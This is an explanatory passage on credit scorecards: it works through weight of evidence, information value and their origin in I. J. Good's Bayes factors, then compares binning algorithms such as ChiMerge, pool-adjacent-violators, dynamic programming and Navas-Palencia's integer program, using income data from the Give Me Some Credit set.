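# Weight of evidence and monotone binning in credit scoring, and their use in auditing learned scoring models

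## What is a scorecard, and what does weight of evidence measure?

A credit scorecard is a table that turns facts about a loan applicant, called features, into points. It divides each feature into ranges called bins. Each row covers one bin, for example a monthly income between 7,000 and 10,000, and every applicant in that bin receives the same number of points. The lender adds up each applicant's points and uses the totals to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay.

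Scallan (2011), in *Class(ic) Scorecards*, traces the scorecard format to the 1960s, when people worked out scores by hand and made fewer mistakes in adding than in multiplying. Bins and two-digit whole numbers suited those conditions, but Scallan considers the tradition no longer justified. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describe scorecards as still widespread in retail lending and acceptable to regulators. They built two scorecards from public data and printed enough intermediate figures for a reader to follow the arithmetic from raw counts to points.

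### Default, odds and logistic regression

A lender builds a scorecard from past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. Those who defaulted within the period observed are the bads, and the rest are the goods. Whoever builds the scorecard must first define default. Poretschkin and Naeven used the Give Me Some Credit data set, in which a bad is a borrower who fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. They kept 30 per cent of its 150,000 records for testing. The remaining 105,000 included 7,018 bads, or 6.7 per cent.

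The same fact can be expressed as log odds, which suit scoring better than a probability. The odds of repayment are the number of goods divided by the number of bads, which is 97,982 / 7,018, or about 14 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 2.64. Adding a fixed amount to a probability can push it outside the range from 0 to 1, whereas log odds can take any value. Adding to the log odds multiplies the odds, so each increase of ln 2, about 0.69, doubles them.

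Logistic regression is the statistical method that makes use of this. It assumes that the log odds are a weighted sum of the features:

ln(odds of repayment) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the applicant's features, the b's are slopes and a is a constant. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the constant and slopes that make the outcomes in the data most probable. If L is the resulting log odds, the probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ), an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 and 1.

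Raw income fits this formula badly. With a single slope, a rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a month must shift the log odds as much as a rise from 12,000 to 13,000, and the formula has no income value to use for an applicant who left the field blank. Binning avoids both problems because each bin can have its own value, including a bin for missing income.

### From raw data to a points table

After defining default, the developers clean the data and drop features they cannot or do not want to use. Poretschkin and Naeven discarded age and number of dependants on ethical grounds. The developers then cut each remaining feature into bins, following common industry conventions that are not legal requirements. Each bin must hold at least 5 per cent of borrowers and include some goods and some bads, and risk must move in one direction from bin to bin. They assign each bin a number, its weight of evidence,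 which replaces the raw value. They drop features that separate goods from bads too weakly, fit a logistic regression on the rest to get one slope per feature, and test the result on held-out records. Finally, they rescale the slopes and weights of evidence into whole-number points.

For one of the two scorecards, an algorithm set the cut points and picked the features step by step. For the other, the researchers did both by hand, using tables of counts. The table for monthly income is enough to show the central calculation.

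### Weight of evidence, worked for income

The weight of evidence (WoE) of a bin compares two shares:

WoE = ln(share of all goods in the bin / share of all bads in the bin)

A bin that holds the same share of the goods as of the bads has a WoE of 0 and is exactly as risky as the population. A positive WoE means the bin is safer than average. Some works, including *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026), put the share of bads in the numerator, which reverses the sign.

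The information value (IV) summarizes a feature in one number. For each bin, the product is the bin's share of all goods minus its share of all bads, times its WoE. The IV is the sum of these products. The table gives Poretschkin and Naeven's counts for income, along with the shares and products calculated from them.

| Monthly income | Borrowers | Bads | Share of goods | Share of bads | WoE | Product |
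|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 20,723 | 1,136 | 0.1999 | 0.1619 | 0.21 | 0.0080 |
| 0 to 2,692 | 14,047 | 1,236 | 0.1307 | 0.1761 | −0.30 | 0.0135 |
| 2,692 to 4,000 | 14,316 | 1,306 | 0.1328 | 0.1861 | −0.34 | 0.0180 |
| 4,000 to 5,382 | 13,778 | 1,071 | 0.1297 | 0.1526 | −0.16 | 0.0037 |
| 5,382 to 7,059 | 14,045 | 898 | 0.1342 | 0.1280 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| 7,059 to 9,900 | 14,092 | 758 | 0.1361 | 0.1080 | 0.23 | 0.0065 |
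| 9,900 and over | 13,999 | 613 | 0.1366 | 0.0873 | 0.45 | 0.0220 |
| All | 105,000 | 7,018 | 1 | 1 | | 0.0721 |

The top bin holds 13,999 people, 613 bads and 13,386 goods. It contains 13.66 per cent of all the goods but only 8.73 per cent of all the bads, so its WoE is ln(0.1366 / 0.0873) = 0.45. The seven products add up to an IV of 0.0721 (the rounded figures in the column add up to 0.0720).

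In the table, borrowers with no recorded income were safer than average. The blank field alone would not have shown this, and it justifies giving them their own bin. The poorest bin was slightly less risky than the one above it. The table's cut points came from a mechanical rule that puts roughly equal numbers of people in each income bin. For the final scorecard, the researchers redrew them by hand to make five wider bins, with WoE rising from each bin to the next.

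### Where the name comes from

The phrase is older than credit scoring's use of it, and it had a precise meaning before lenders took it up. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park, set out the history in a survey published in 1985. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, considers a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E and asks how strongly E favours H. The answer, Good argues, can depend only on how probable E is if H is true and how probable E is if H is false. Together with the starting probability of H, it must also be enough to fix the final probability. Only the ratio of the two probabilities meets these conditions. Good further wanted the weights of successive pieces of evidence to add, like weights in a pair of scales, and that calls for the logarithm:

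W = log(probability of E if H is true / probability of E if H is false)

Turing called the ratio inside the logarithm the factor in favour of H. Statisticians now call it the Bayes factor, after Bayes' theorem, from which it follows. Good states the basic property of weight of evidence as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

Scorecard WoE is this quantity when the hypothesis is "this borrower will repay" and the evidence is "this borrower's income falls in this bin". The two shares in the income table estimate the two probabilities. Good's rule then holds exactly. The population's log odds of repayment are 2.64 and the top bin adds 0.45, which gives 3.08 when the terms are added before rounding. The bin's own odds of 13,386 to 613 give the same log odds.

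The codebreakers in Good's survey measured evidence in bans and tenths of a ban, or decibans. Good thought a deciban, which turns even odds into about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. Being in the top income bin provides 1.9 decibans, which is real but weak evidence.

### Why one feature has a slope of exactly 1

Suppose a logistic regression contains a single feature, income, with each borrower's raw income replaced by the WoE of the bin. The slope is then exactly 1 and the constant is the population's log odds. To see why, put those two values into the formula. For any bin it gives

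ln(all goods / all bads) + WoE = ln(goods in the bin / bads in the bin)

because the population totals cancel. The right-hand side is the log odds actually observed in the bin. The model therefore predicts in every bin precisely the default rate that occurred there, and no model that treats the members of a bin alike can make the data more probable than that. So these are the maximum likelihood values. (The result needs the WoE and the regression to come from the same records, and a plain regression with no penalty on large slopes.)

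With several features, the slopes move away from 1 because the features' weights of evidence usually can't just be added. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, a short paper that the US National Security Agency released in 2011, shows in its second theorem that weights add when the pieces of evidence are statistically independent, both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. In credit scoring, this means that among the goods, income must carry no information about, say, late payments, and likewise among the bads. Real features seldom meet this condition. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), a paper on explaining machine-learning models, restates the general rule that the weight of two pieces of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*.

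If someone enters the income feature twice by mistake, adding both WoEs at full value credits a top-bin borrower with 0.90 and multiplies the odds by 2.4, when the true factor is 1.6. The regression corrects for this by fitting two slopes that sum to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5. Features that partly overlap usually lose part of their slope in the same way. This correction is cruder than Good's rule because each feature has the same slope for every borrower, while the evidence it adds can depend on the rest of the borrower's record. Overlap can also push a slope above 1 or below 0. When two features are near-duplicates, the slopes become erratic, so the automated version of Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard drops any feature that the others predict too closely.

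### From weight of evidence to points

Log odds such as 3.08 are awkward to read, so lenders stretch the scale. They choose how many points should correspond to a doubling of the odds of repayment, the points to double the odds (PDO). Poretschkin and Naeven chose 20. A doubling adds ln 2 to the log odds, so each unit of log odds must be worth 20 / ln 2 = 28.9 points, and the points for a bin are

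points = 28.9 × slope × WoE

rounded to a whole number. A fixed offset, here 600, sets the general level of the scores and has no effect on the differences between applicants. The next table sets the points that two features would earn at a slope of 1 beside those in the hand-built scorecard.

| Feature and bin | WoE | Points at slope 1 | Points in the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income missing | 0.211 | 6.1 | 2 |
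| Income up to 3,000 | −0.334 | −9.6 | −3 |
| Income 3,000 to 5,000 | −0.227 | −6.5 | −2 |
| Income 5,000 to 7,000 | 0.009 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Income 7,000 to 10,000 | 0.231 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Income 10,000 and over | 0.464 | 13.4 | 5 |
| Never 30–59 days late | 0.532 | 15.4 | 8 |
| Once 30–59 days late | −0.882 | −25.4 | −14 |
| Twice or more 30–59 days late | −1.895 | −54.7 | −29 |

An income above 10,000 earns 5 points in the full scorecard, but would earn 13 if income were the only feature. Only slopes between 0.34 and 0.36 reproduce all six rounded income entries, so income has lost roughly two-thirds of its standalone weight. The late-payment feature has a slope of about 0.53. When that feature is considered alone, borrowers who were never 30 to 59 days late have odds of repayment about four times as high as those who were late once. In the full scorecard, the gap between them is 22 points, a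 factor of only 2.1, because other features, such as more serious arrears and heavy use of credit limits, provide some of the same evidence. Points therefore measure what a feature contributes within a particular scorecard, and adding or removing another feature will change them even though the WoE values stay the same.

### What information value measures

IV can also be read as the average WoE over the goods minus the average WoE over the bads, which explains its formula. For income, these averages are +0.036 and −0.036, so the IV is 0.072. The absolute value of each average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. This measure depends on which distribution comes first. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) proves that IV is the sum of the divergences in both directions.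 IV is therefore symmetric, because swapping goods and bads changes the sign of both factors in every product and leaves the total the same. This sum is called the Jeffreys divergence. It is zero only when goods and bads are distributed identically over the bins, and it has no general upper limit, as *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities* (2002) points out. A bin with no bads would make it infinite, which is one reason for the rule against such bins.

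Developers use IV to decide which features to keep, usually with fixed cut-offs. The best-known set comes from a textbook by Naeem Siddiqi: below 0.02 a feature is not useful, from 0.02 to 0.1 weak, from 0.1 to 0.3 medium, from 0.3 to 0.5 strong, and above 0.5 suspiciously good. Poretschkin and Naeven kept features with an IV of at least 0.02 in their hand-built scorecard, so income passed.

These cutoffs don't follow from the mathematics. Rojas, Alvarez and Rojas (2023), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Information Value (IV)*, looked for a theoretical justification and found none; they suppose that the values come from practical experience. The labels also differ between sources. Income, at 0.072, is "weak" on Siddiqi's scale but "medium" on the one Sudjianto and Burakov give, where "weak" means below 0.02.

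The more serious trouble is that a fixed cut-off ignores how much data stands behind the estimate. A feature with no connection to default still shows some IV by luck, on average about

(number of bins − 1) × (1/goods + 1/bads)

For the income table that is 0.0009, so a threshold of 0.02 gives ample protection against worthless features. With ten bins, many goods and only 100 bads, it is 0.09, and a worthless feature will usually exceed 0.02. In simulations with very unequal numbers of goods and bads, Rojas and colleagues found that the popular rule "IV above 0.1" accepted a useless feature in almost 40 per cent of runs.

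Burakov and Sudjianto propose reporting IV with a margin of error. The standard error of a bin's WoE is √(1/goods + 1/bads), using the counts in that bin, and the bins' errors combine into a standard error for the IV. For the income table, their formula gives a narrow 95 per cent interval, from about 0.065 to 0.079. A small lender with the same proportions but a hundredth of the borrowers, including about 70 bads in all, would have an interval from 0.006 to 0.138 and could not tell whether income was useless, weak or medium. The formula treats the bins as roughly independent and does not account for the search for good cut points or the number of features tested, so Burakov and Sudjianto call the corresponding significance test a screening heuristic. Even so, an interval is a better guide than comparing the IV with 0.02 alone.

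### Judging a whole model, and the learned alternative

IV rates one feature. The usual measure for a complete model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad as riskier than a randomly chosen good, with a tie counting as half. *The Gini–Bayes Connection* (Burakov, 2026) works through a portfolio of 95 goods and 20 bads in five rating bands, which makes 1,900 pairs. The bad is in the riskier band in 1,192 pairs, the good is in 357, and 351 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,192 + 175.5) / 1,900 = 0.72. Lenders often quote this as a Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUROC minus 1, here 0.44.

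Income alone predicts default only weakly. The seven bins in the first table give an AUROC of about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Poretschkin and Naeven's complete hand-built scorecard reached 0.85 on the test records. The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers, so it would stay the same if the model doubled everyone's predicted odds of default. A lender who sets prices or reserves from predicted probabilities therefore has to check those probabilities separately.

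The main alternatives to scorecards are learned scoring models, whose structure and coefficients both come from the data. The leading kind in lending is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) exceeds 60 per cent, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting starts with one small tree and repeatedly adds another fitted to the remaining errors, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction for an applicant is the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

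A single tree can split on utilisation and then on late payments, so the effect of one can depend on the other. A scorecard of the kind described above cannot represent this dependence. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant using 85 per cent of the available credit. The WoE is the same whether the credit file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent arrears, whereas boosted trees can treat the two cases differently. However, the effect of utilisation is then spread over many trees, so an applicant or examiner can no longer read it from a few rows, as in a scorecard.

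## How are the cut points chosen, and in what sense are they optimal?

Every figure in a points table depends on where the developers cut the features. If they move the lower edge of the top income bin from 9,900 to 8,000, the counts in two bins change, and so do the WoE, the slope and the points. Developers can place the cuts by hand or with an algorithm, and many of the algorithms have "optimal" in their names.

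*Optimal binning* (Navas-Palencia, 2020) describes the two-stage method behind OptBinning, an open-source Python library. A quick rule first cuts the feature into many small intervals, called pre-bins. An algorithm then merges neighbouring pre-bins until the result meets the developer's conditions. The income table of Poretschkin and Naeven can serve as a small example, with its six income ranges as the pre-bins. Borrowers with no recorded income stay in their own bin, which the algorithm does not merge.

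### Equal-frequency bins

Equal-frequency binning, used for the income table, sorts borrowers by the feature and cuts the list into groups of about the same size. Equal-width bins would work worse for income, because a few very high earners would widen the range and leave nearly everyone in the lowest bin.

Equal-frequency binning ignores defaults, so its cuts depend on the number of borrowers and not on where risk changes. In the income table it separated two groups with nearly the same default rate, 8.80 per cent below 2,692 and 9.12 per cent from there to 4,000. The higher-income group also has the higher rate, which is the wrong order for a lender who expects risk to fall as income rises. Equal-frequency bins are therefore more useful as a starting point than as final bins, since each has enough borrowers for a fair estimate of its default rate.

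### Splitting by entropy and merging by chi-square

A decision tree starts with all borrowers in one group and looks for the cut that best separates goods from bads. The usual yardstick is entropy. For a group with default rate p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and 1 when goods and bads are equally common. The information gain of a cut is the entropy of the group minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by size. The 84,277 borrowers with a recorded income have a default rate of 6.98 per cent and an entropy of 0.365. Among the five cut points in the table, 5,382 gives the largest gain, 0.0028, and 7,059 comes next with 0.0026. The tree would therefore cut at 5,382 and repeat the search on each side.

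The algorithm stops when it reaches a maximum number of bins or when the gain becomes too small. Minimum description length provides a more principled stopping rule. Lopes (2026), in *Optimal Binning and Weight of Evidence Framework for Modeling*, the manual for an R package, describes a version that adds the length of the code for the bins to the length of the code for the outcomes given the bins. This version keeps merging bins only while the total falls.

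Poretschkin and Naeven let a tree choose cut points from all the incomes in their data. The software rejected every split that broke the usual rules on order and minimum bin size. The tree made eight income bins, compared with five in the hand-built scorecard. Two neighbouring bins, 3,332.5 to 3,920.5 and 3,920.5 to 4,621.5, had WoEs of −0.246 and −0.220 and received the same −3 points, and the researchers expect a human expert would merge them. A tree also never revisits a cut, so it will miss the best pair of cuts if that pair does not include the best single cut.

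ChiMerge works in the opposite direction, from many bins to few. It computes a chi-square statistic for every pair of adjacent bins, merges the pair with the lowest value, and repeats until all remaining values exceed a threshold. For two bins, the statistic is the squared difference between their default rates, divided by the variance this difference would have if both bins had the same true default rate. The next table gives the chi-square values for income and the IV that each merger would lose.

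| Neighbouring income bins | Default rates | Chi-square | IV lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,692 and 2,692 to 4,000 | 8.80%, 9.12% | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| 2,692 to 4,000 and 4,000 to 5,382 | 9.12%, 7.77% | 16.5 | 0.0023 |
| 4,000 to 5,382 and 5,382 to 7,059 | 7.77%, 6.39% | 20.1 | 0.0030 |
| 5,382 to 7,059 and 7,059 to 9,900 | 6.39%, 5.38% | 13.1 | 0.0021 |
| 7,059 to 9,900 and 9,900 and over | 5.38%, 4.38% | 15.1 | 0.0027 |

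At the 5 per cent significance level, the threshold is 3.84. ChiMerge would combine the two lowest bins and stop, because the chi-square between the merged bin and its neighbour is 16.7. The result depends on the significance level, as Lopes notes, and on the sample size. With the same default rates and a tenth of the borrowers, every value in the table would be a tenth as large and fall below the threshold, so ChiMerge would keep merging.

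### Pooling bins that break the order

ChiMerge's rule does not require the default rates to be in order, so the income bins came out in order only by chance. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm produces a monotone binning directly. It moves along the pre-bins and compares each bin's default rate with the previous one. When two rates are out of order, it merges the bins, computes their joint rate and checks backwards, because the new rate may be out of order with that of an earlier bin.

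For income, one merger is enough to make the WoEs monotone. The two lowest bins together hold 28,363 borrowers, of whom 2,542 defaulted, a rate of 8.96 per cent. Their WoEs of −0.30 and −0.34 become a single WoE of −0.32, and the sequence then rises through −0.16, 0.05, 0.23 and 0.45. The feature's IV drops from 0.0721 to 0.0720. The merger can have lost little real information, because if both bins had the same true default rate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in three.

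This procedure produces an isotonic regression, the monotone curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Top_Katz, a user of the SAS statistical software forum, points out that the curve consists of flat stretches, each at the average default rate within it, and so amounts to a set of bins. A little algebra shows that pooling also gives the highest IV of any monotone binning of the same pre-bins.

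Take a bin with n borrowers and default rate r, and let G and B be the total numbers of goods and bads. The bin's contribution to IV is n × φ(r), where

φ(r) = ((1 − r)/G − r/B) × ln(B(1 − r) / (G r))

The second derivative of φ is

(1/G + 1/B) / (r(1 − r)) + 1/(G r²) + 1/(B(1 − r)²)

which is positive for every rate between 0 and 1. The function is therefore convex: its graph bends upwards, and a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. Merging two bins replaces two points on the curve with one at their average rate, so it can never raise IV and costs nothing only when the two rates are equal. A developer who wants a high IV should merge as little as the monotone constraint allows.

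Convexity also shows that no other monotone binning has a higher IV than the pooled one. In any binning where risk falls from bin to bin, each bin has a tangent to φ at its default rate. Because the tangent is straight, the bin's IV equals the sum, over its pre-bins, of the number of borrowers times the tangent's height at the pre-bin's own rate. The tangents' slopes fall from bin to bin because the rates fall and φ is convex. Within a block that pooling has merged, the rates tend to rise instead, with the opening pre-bins on average no riskier than the block. The larger slopes therefore tend to multiply the lower rates, so replacing each rate with the block's average cannot reduce the sum over the block's pre-bins. No tangent rises above φ, so the new sum is at most the block's number of borrowers times φ at its average rate, which is the IV of the pooled bin.

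The argument depends only on IV's convexity, so pooling also gives the best monotone bins by entropy or likelihood. The drawback of pooling, as Top_Katz says, is that the developer cannot control the number or size of the bins.

### Why limits on number and size call for a search

Suppose a lender wants only three income bins, plus the one for missing values. There are six ways to merge the five pooled bins into three groups of neighbours, few enough to check by hand. Cuts at 5,382 and 9,900 give the highest IV, 0.0675.

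Twenty pre-bins have 19 boundaries between them. Keeping or removing each boundary gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible partitions, of which 3,876 have exactly five bins. A computer can check all of these, but 100 pre-bins have about 6 × 10²⁹ partitions, which is too many to check one by one.

Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by reusing partial answers. Top_Katz traces its use for grouping data to a 1958 paper by Walter Fisher. Let V(i, j) be the IV of a bin that ends at pre-bin i and starts at pre-bin j. The best total for the first i pre-bins is then

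best(i) = the largest value of best(j − 1) + V(i, j) over all starting points j

The algorithm fills in this table from left to right and keeps only the best binning of each initial segment of the variable's range. This finds the optimal binning if earlier bins don't restrict later ones. Under a monotone constraint it can miss the optimum, because the last bin of a segment limits which bins can follow it.

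In an invented example, a feature has four pre-bins, risk must rise from left to right, and each final bin must hold between 500 and 1,100 borrowers.

| Pre-bin | Borrowers | Bads | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 | 10.0% |
| B | 400 | 80 | 20.0% |
| C | 600 | 240 | 40.0% |
| D | 600 | 220 | 36.7% |

For the first three pre-bins, merging A with B gives an IV of 0.355, while merging B with C gives 0.313. The simple table keeps only the binning with the higher IV. D then cannot follow C as a separate bin, because its default rate is lower than C's, and the two cannot be merged, because together they have 1,200 borrowers, which is too many. The algorithm therefore finds no solution, even though A, then B with C, then D is a valid binning, with default rates of 10, 32 and 36.7 per cent and an IV of 0.370.

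The repair is to keep one entry for every possible last bin instead of one for every stretch. Let F(i, j) be the highest IV of a monotone binning of the first i pre-bins whose last bin starts at j. When j is 1 there is only one bin and F(i, 1) = V(i, 1). Otherwise

F(i, j) = V(i, j) + the largest F(j − 1, h)

where h runs over the starting points for which the preceding bin is no riskier than the new one. In the example, the table now has separate entries for stretches that end in C and in B with C, and D can follow the latter. Twenty pre-bins give 210 possible bins and 1,330 pairs of possible neighbours to compare, which takes a computer almost no time. A minimum gap between default rates, or a test that neighbours differ significantly, also concerns pairs of neighbours and fits into the same comparison. A limit on the number of bins needs one more index, for the bins used so far.

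Simpler methods fail in the same way. Someone merging bins step by step would start with B, which is too small, and join it to A because that loses less IV than joining it to C. C and D are then out of order, and merging them breaks the size limit. SAS's *OPTBINNING Procedure* gives this kind of failure as the reason for replacing stepwise merging: each repair can break a rule the bins already satisfied, and the analyst may run out of options even though valid solutions exist.

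Top_Katz favours pooling first and then running Fisher's dynamic programming on the pooled bins, but warns that the result is often, not always, the best one. The warning matters when bin size is limited. In the example, pooling would immediately join C and D, exceeding the maximum size. If the only extra condition is a cap on the number of bins, the tangent argument still applies because some best solution always consists of whole pooled blocks, so pooling first loses no IV.

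SAS's procedure turns the problem into a search for the shortest path through a network, which is another form of dynamic programming. The nodes are boundaries between fine bins, and each permitted final bin is a link between two nodes, with its own length. A bin that breaks a size limit gets no link.

### Navas-Palencia's integer program

Mixed-integer programming gives the developer more freedom. The developer writes the conditions as equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard, general-purpose software then searches for the best solution and proves that no better one exists.

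Navas-Palencia uses a triangular grid of unknowns, each 0 or 1. X(i, j) is 1 if pre-bin j belongs to a final bin that ends at pre-bin i. This is the grid for the income example after merging the two lowest ranges:

| Final bin ends at | Pre-bin 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
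| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

IV poses a difficulty, because it contains logarithms of ratios and solvers work best with plain sums. Navas-Palencia gets round this by computing V(i, j), the IV of every possible bin, before the search begins. The program then maximises

the sum over i of { V(i, i) X(i, i) + the sum over j < i of [V(i, j) − V(i, j + 1)] X(i, j) }

The differences in each row cancel, leaving the IV of the bin that the row describes. For instance, the second row of the income grid gives V(2, 2) + V(2, 1) − V(2, 2) = V(2, 1), or 0.0314, the IV of the merged bin. The same method gives D(i), the default rate of the bin that ends at i, which is 0 if no bin ends there. The main conditions are then all linear. In the table, r(j) is the number of borrowers in pre-bin j.

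| Condition | Inequality or equation |
|---|---|
| Every pre-bin belongs to exactly one bin | sum over i of X(i, j) = 1 |
| Bins contain no gaps | X(i, j) ≤ X(i, j + 1) |
| The number of bins lies within limits | minimum ≤ sum of X(i, i) ≤ maximum |
| Each bin's size lies within limits | minimum × X(i, i) ≤ sum over j of r(j) X(i, j) ≤ maximum × X(i, i) |
| Risk rises by at least β between bins | D(z) + β(X(i, i) + X(z, z) − 1) ≤ D(i) + 1 − X(i, i), for z < i |

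The term 1 − X(i, i) in the last row switches the condition off when no bin ends at i, since a default rate can't exceed 1. Similar limits apply to the numbers of goods and bads in each bin. A developer can also require neighbouring bins to differ significantly. The program tests all pairs of possible neighbours in advance, for example with a Z-test, and forbids the pairs that fail. For income, this rule would prevent the two lowest ranges from being separate bins even without a monotone constraint. Every other pair in the table of chi-square values would pass.

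Besides ascending and descending risk, the program allows a peak, where risk rises and then falls, and a valley, where it falls and then rises, and it chooses the turning point for both. Concave and convex options restrict how the steps between bins change. The developer must decide which shape makes sense, separately from the optimisation, or leave the choice to a small decision tree. Navas-Palencia collected 417 examples for the tree and held back 126 for testing. The tree picked the right trend for 111 of the 126, but for only 10 of the 17 valleys among them. Navas-Palencia also favoured an ascending or descending trend in the training labels whenever a peak or valley improved IV by less than 10 per cent, because ascending and descending trends take less time to solve.

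### How long the search takes

Navas-Palencia's program solves ordinary binning problems quickly. It took 0.08 seconds on one core of a laptop processor to bin a feature from 10,459 credit records into ten monotone bins. A categorical feature with 58 types of employer, from 307,511 loan applications, took 0.25 seconds, most of it spent preparing the data. Harder tests on the same loan applications used far more pre-bins than a scorecard normally needs.

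| Feature | Pre-bins | Required trend | Seconds | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative population of home region | 48 | Peak | 12.7 | 0.0376 |
| Relative population of home region | 77 | Peak | 140.9 | 0.0378 |
| Relative population of home region | 77 | Descending | 0.9 | 0.0339 |
| Days employed | 100 | Ascending | 2.3 | 0.0518 |
| Days employed | 100 | Peak | Over 1,000, unfinished | 0.1179 |

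The required trend affects solving time more than the number of pre-bins does. Requiring a peak multiplies the solving time because the turning point is unknown, and Navas-Palencia suggests fixing it in advance with a rule of thumb. For the unfinished problem, a commercial local-search program found the best known solution within 30 seconds, though a local search cannot prove that no better one exists. Using more pre-bins may also bring little benefit. Going from 48 to 77 took eleven times as long and raised IV by half a per cent.

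Top_Katz had a much worse experience with integer programming. The test data were 1,000 German loans with 923 distinct amounts, and the program treated each amount as its own pre-bin, which allows 426,426 possible bins before any limit on size. It found four monotone bins with an IV of 0.125, against 0.088 for bins from a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by random variation and selection. But trying all 130 million ways to make four bins was faster, and in most of the other experiments the solver did not finish. The size of Navas-Palencia's problem depends only on the number of pre-bins, not on the number of borrowers or distinct values, so that method's speed comes largely from its quick first stage.

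### Routines with misleading names

Some routines named after exact methods do not carry out such a search. The R package that Lopes maintains offers 37 binning algorithms, including "Monotonic Binning via Linear Programming". Linear programming is a family of exact methods, but Lopes states that this routine does not call a linear programming solver. It makes equal-frequency pre-bins, merges the small ones, and then merges neighbours that break the order or whose merger loses the least IV. This is a greedy heuristic, which takes the step that looks best at each stage and never undoes it. RDocumentation's *ob_numerical_mblp*, the help page for an older version, says that greedy methods do not guarantee an optimal result. According to RDocumentation's *ob_numerical_dp*, the routine named after dynamic programming is also a greedy heuristic that only resembles that method.

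Lopes defends the shortcut by arguing that exact programs scale poorly beyond about 10,000 records. That is a fair objection to programs that assign each record to a bin individually, but not to programs that work on pre-bins. Navas-Palencia's program, which works on pre-bins, took a quarter of a second on 307,511 applications.

The R routine can report that it has converged even when the bins are not monotone, although its description guarantees monotonicity. It stops merging when it reaches the minimum number of bins, even if some are still out of order. An earlier version could also stop too soon because IV had almost stopped changing. The only reliable way for someone checking a scorecard to confirm monotonicity is to look at the WoE values.

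### What "optimal" leaves out

Even an exact search is optimal only for the problem it is given, which includes the choice of pre-bins. TIBCO's *Weight of Evidence (WoE) Technical Notes* describe another commercial product's solutions as locally optimal given the starting partitions. With 20 equal-frequency pre-bins, for example, the highest covers the top 5 per cent of a feature's values. If risk changes sharply within the top 2 per cent, no later step can recover the change.

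Lopes measured the effect on two large public data sets by raising the maximum number of pre-bins from 20 to 200 while keeping the limits on final bins unchanged. For numerical features with long tails, the median IV on held-out records rose by 129 per cent in one data set and 39 per cent in the other. In one of the data sets, though, the 25 strongest features lost 15 per cent of their held-out IV, and for about half of all features 20 was the best setting tried. Lopes recommends tuning the number of pre-bins for each feature on held-out data, because choosing by IV on the training records would always lead to more pre-bins.

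The best cuts can also depend on the objective. If monotonicity is the only condition, pooling is best by every convex measure, but once the developer limits the number of bins, the measures can favour different cuts. For three income bins, IV favours cuts at 5,382 and 9,900. Squared error, the criterion in Fisher's method, narrowly favours 5,382 and 7,059, which would lower the IV from 0.0675 to 0.0669. SAS's procedure uses a different objective, which weights each link in its network by the distance between the WoE of a final bin and the WoEs of the fine bins inside it. In another forum post, Top_Katz reports cases where SAS's method with guaranteed monotonicity produced a lower IV than a simpler method whose bins also turned out to be monotone.

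All these methods also treat the default rates in one sample as the true rates. A search through half a million partitions will find some that fit chance patterns in that sample, and minimum bin sizes and significance tests only partly protect against this.

Finally, the methods choose the cuts for each feature without considering the other features. In Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard, income kept only about a third of its standalone weight because other features supplied much of the same evidence. A cut that raises the IV of income adds little to the scorecard if the late-payment record already separates the same borrowers. To optimise the complete model, a program would have to choose the cuts for all features together and refit the regression for each combination. Ten features with 20 pre-bins each have 2¹⁹⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷.

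Higher IV for single features does not necessarily make a scorecard noticeably better. Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard with tree-made bins reached an AUROC of 0.8517, and the one with hand-made bins reached 0.8502. This small gap is not due to the cut points alone, because the features for the two scorecards were also selected by different methods.

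## When is it right to force risk to rise or fall steadily?

A binning algorithm will impose whatever direction the developer chooses, so the developer first has to decide whether risk should rise or fall steadily with a feature. Poretschkin and Naeven wrote down an expected direction and a reason for every feature they used. They expected risk to fall as income rises, because more money is left for repayments. They expected it to rise with the debt ratio, which compares debt payments and living costs with income, because less money is left. They also expected higher risk from people who have often paid late, since they are likely to do so again. Navas-Palencia adds legal compliance as a reason to impose a direction, although doing so is a convention and not a legal requirement.

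### Thin data and fair treatment

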